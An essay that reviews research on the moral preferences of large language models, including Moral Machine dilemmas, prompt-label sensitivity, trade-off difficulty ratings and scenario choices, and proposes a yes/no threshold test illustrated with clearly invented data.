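In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models text versions of the Moral Machine dilemmas. In each, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which spare different groups. Most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but some of their preferences were much stronger than people's. Takemoto suggested that models lean towards more uncompromising decisions.

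*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), a follow-up with 52 models, measured this more fully. The strength of a preference is the share of dilemmas in which a respondent spares one kind of group minus the share in which it spares the other. The preference for humans over pets was about 0.6 among human respondents and above 0.9 among the GPT-4 models, which means that human respondents saved the humans about 80% of the time and the GPT-4 models more than 95%. GPT-4's preference for sparing people who were obeying the law was 0.6, compared with about 0.3 among human respondents.

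However, the 0.6 combines many people's choices, just as an average rating does. If 80% of people always saved the humans and 20% always saved the pets, the average would be 0.6 even though each person was as absolute as GPT-4.

A general habit of giving absolute answers doesn't explain the whole pattern either, because some of the models' preferences were weaker than people's. Most GPT-4o models preferred the young over the old by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people. A model's choice also may not reflect the value it seems to express. Google's PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group, and when Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that fewer people would die, apparently because it had misread the dilemma.

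Forced choices can exaggerate people's preferences as well. Takemoto notes that many participants in similar dilemmas took a neutral option when they had one. Models that avoid choosing are also excluded from the analysis. Takemoto left out the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it almost never picked a case.

### Preferences that depend on labels

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) argues that conclusions like these are unreliable. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the preferences of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reversed. They also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the groups unevenly between the two labels. "Case 1" saved the larger group in about 75% of the relevant dilemmas, and the pets in about 75% of the dilemmas between pets and humans. A model that always answered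 "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer larger groups over smaller ones and pets over humans, each by 0.5. Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier method for generating dilemmas, so their results probably have the same problem.

This objection doesn't apply to GPT-4's strongest preferences, which were for saving larger groups and for saving humans. A habit of choosing one label would raise one of these scores and lower the other. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on both, so it must have been responding to the dilemmas. In the choice between pedestrians and passengers, however, the pedestrians were always under the same label, so a model that ignored the dilemma and always chose one label would appear to have an absolute preference.

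Oh and Demberg then balanced the labels and varied the prompt in small ways, for example by swapping the two cases or turning the instruction into a question. Only 13% of the answers from Llama-3.1 70b, the largest open model they tested, were the same across all 16 versions. But its stability depended on what distinguished the two groups:

| Groups differ in | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Species (humans or pets) | 16% |
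| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Here an answer counts as changed unless it is the same across three versions of the prompt, so with random guessing 75% of answers would count as changed. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. For gender and fitness, another explanation is that the model has no preference, so when it must choose between sparing a man and sparing a woman, the label may determine its answer. On the two contrasts where models seemed most absolute, their preferences mostly stayed the same across prompts.

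The model could also do the task. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, it chose the option with no deaths 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so only 51% of the time with the letters, about the same as guessing, because it favoured "(B)" whatever the content. In a forced choice, a bias towards one label can therefore make a model look callous.

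### Difficult choices, similar answers

These dilemmas all concern life and death, so they bear only indirectly on minor wrongs. *Crocodile Tears*, a December 2025 working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu of Harvard's Allen Lab, tested decisiveness with less dramatic choices. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.2 three kinds of trade-off, running each model 15 times. A taboo trade-off sets a moral value against a secular one, such as worker safety against profit. A tragic trade-off sets two moral values against each other, such as worker safety against cutting pollution. A routine trade-off involves only secular values.

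The models rated tragic trade-offs about twice as difficult as taboo ones, with averages of 4.69 and 2.30. Yet they preferred the first option in 52 of the 60 tragic trials and the second in only two, while people in earlier research split roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models express anguish about decisions they make almost automatically, and compare this to crocodile tears.

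The data don't fully support that reading. The models answered on a sliding scale, so counting the answers on each side of the midpoint ignores how strongly the models preferred an option. The midpoint seems to be 4, and the average answer was 1.48 for taboo trade-offs and 2.65 for tragic ones. The models' preferences were therefore about half as strong in the tragic cases, which fits their statements that these cases were harder.

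The order of the options may also explain some of the agreement. In the tragic cases, worker safety or flood prevention always came first, and the paper doesn't report reversing the options. The models also preferred the first option in routine trade-offs, where no moral value was at stake, choosing it 26 times and the second only three times. In addition, 15 runs of one model aren't comparable to 15 people, since a person who found the choice agonising might still choose worker safety every time.

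### Models that chose to cheat

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that some models were far from strict. The study gave 28 models 1,367 situations with two possible actions each and asked which they would take. In about half of the situations, a majority of three annotators judged one action clearly better. To avoid the problem of order, the study asked each question in three ways, with the actions in both orders, and averaged the answers.

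Most models usually chose the better action, but there were exceptions in sports and games. In a card game, at least seven of the 28 had a 75% or higher probability of dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, and at least seven preferred to take a shortcut in a marathon. In a later summary, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) report that 11 of the 28 chose to fake a foul in basketball. They speculate that such behaviour is common in the models' training text because it is a fairly minor transgression.

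The marathon shortcut is also in the Schröder set, where GPT-4o-mini rated it more harshly than people did. The two results don't show that models condemn cheating more than people do and then cheat anyway, because they come from different models. "Which would you do?" also differs from "Is this wrong?", since people do things they think are wrong. The 28 models' answers are a good reason not to infer a strict standard of conduct from harsh ratings, but they are weak evidence about current models, because many of the 28 were very small even by the standards of 2023.

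Scherrer and colleagues also found that some models had clear preferences where neither action was obviously better. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and PaLM 2 agreed closely with one another. All four preferred, for example, to refuse to help a terminally ill mother end her life. This is better evidence of decisiveness than the Harvard experiment because the researchers varied the order and wording. They suspect the cause is training on human preferences. However, they didn't collect a distribution of human answers, so the models may be no more decided than many individual people.

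### Asking whether an act is wrong at all

None of these experiments asks directly whether models condemn small wrongs that people let pass. A simple test would be to describe minor acts of increasing severity and ask of each, "Is this wrong at all?" Respondents answer yes or no. As with ranks, the severities should come from a separate group of people. The researcher then fits

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − t)))

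where s is an act's severity, k is how steeply the curve rises and t is the severity at which "yes" reaches 50%. A stricter rater has a lower t. Here is an invented example with the percentage of "yes" answers from people and two models.

| Severity | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 55 | 62 | 99 |
| 4 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
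| 5 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

Interpolation between the rows puts people's 50% crossing point at a severity of 2.8. Model A crosses at the same point, although its answers change much more abruptly. Model B crosses at 1.75, so it condemns acts that most people would excuse. About a quarter of people say "yes" at that severity, which makes model B stricter than roughly three quarters of them. This comparison treats the model as one respondent among many, and people's crossing point is the median person's threshold, so disagreement between people doesn't distort it.

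Temperature doesn't move the crossing point either, though it can change an average rating. If the model answers with a single token, "yes" and "no" are equally likely exactly when their scores are equal, whatever the temperature. A lower temperature only makes the curve steeper.

The test needs safeguards against a habit of saying "yes". Half of the prompts could ask whether the act is entirely acceptable, so that "no" becomes the strict answer. Some acts should be plainly harmless, including a few worded like real wrongs, such as the lift door and the mosquito. A model that condemns those is reacting to something other than severity. If a model's "yes" answers don't rise steadily with the severity people assign to the acts, it orders the acts differently from people, and a single crossing point would hide this.

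Even a clean result wouldn't show whether Model B judges small wrongs more severely than people do, or judges them the same and applies the word "wrong" to milder acts. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish these possibilities, just as ratings can't distinguish severity from shift. But using "wrong" more broadly matters more here than using a rating scale differently, because a user who asks whether it was wrong to shut the lift door will hear "yes" either way.

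The punishment game could serve as a version of the same test, with free punishment and finer steps. The models' limit lies between 15:15 and 16:14, and the game offers no finer splits. With 300 points to divide, a researcher could start at 151:149 and find out how unequal a split has to be before a model punishes it.
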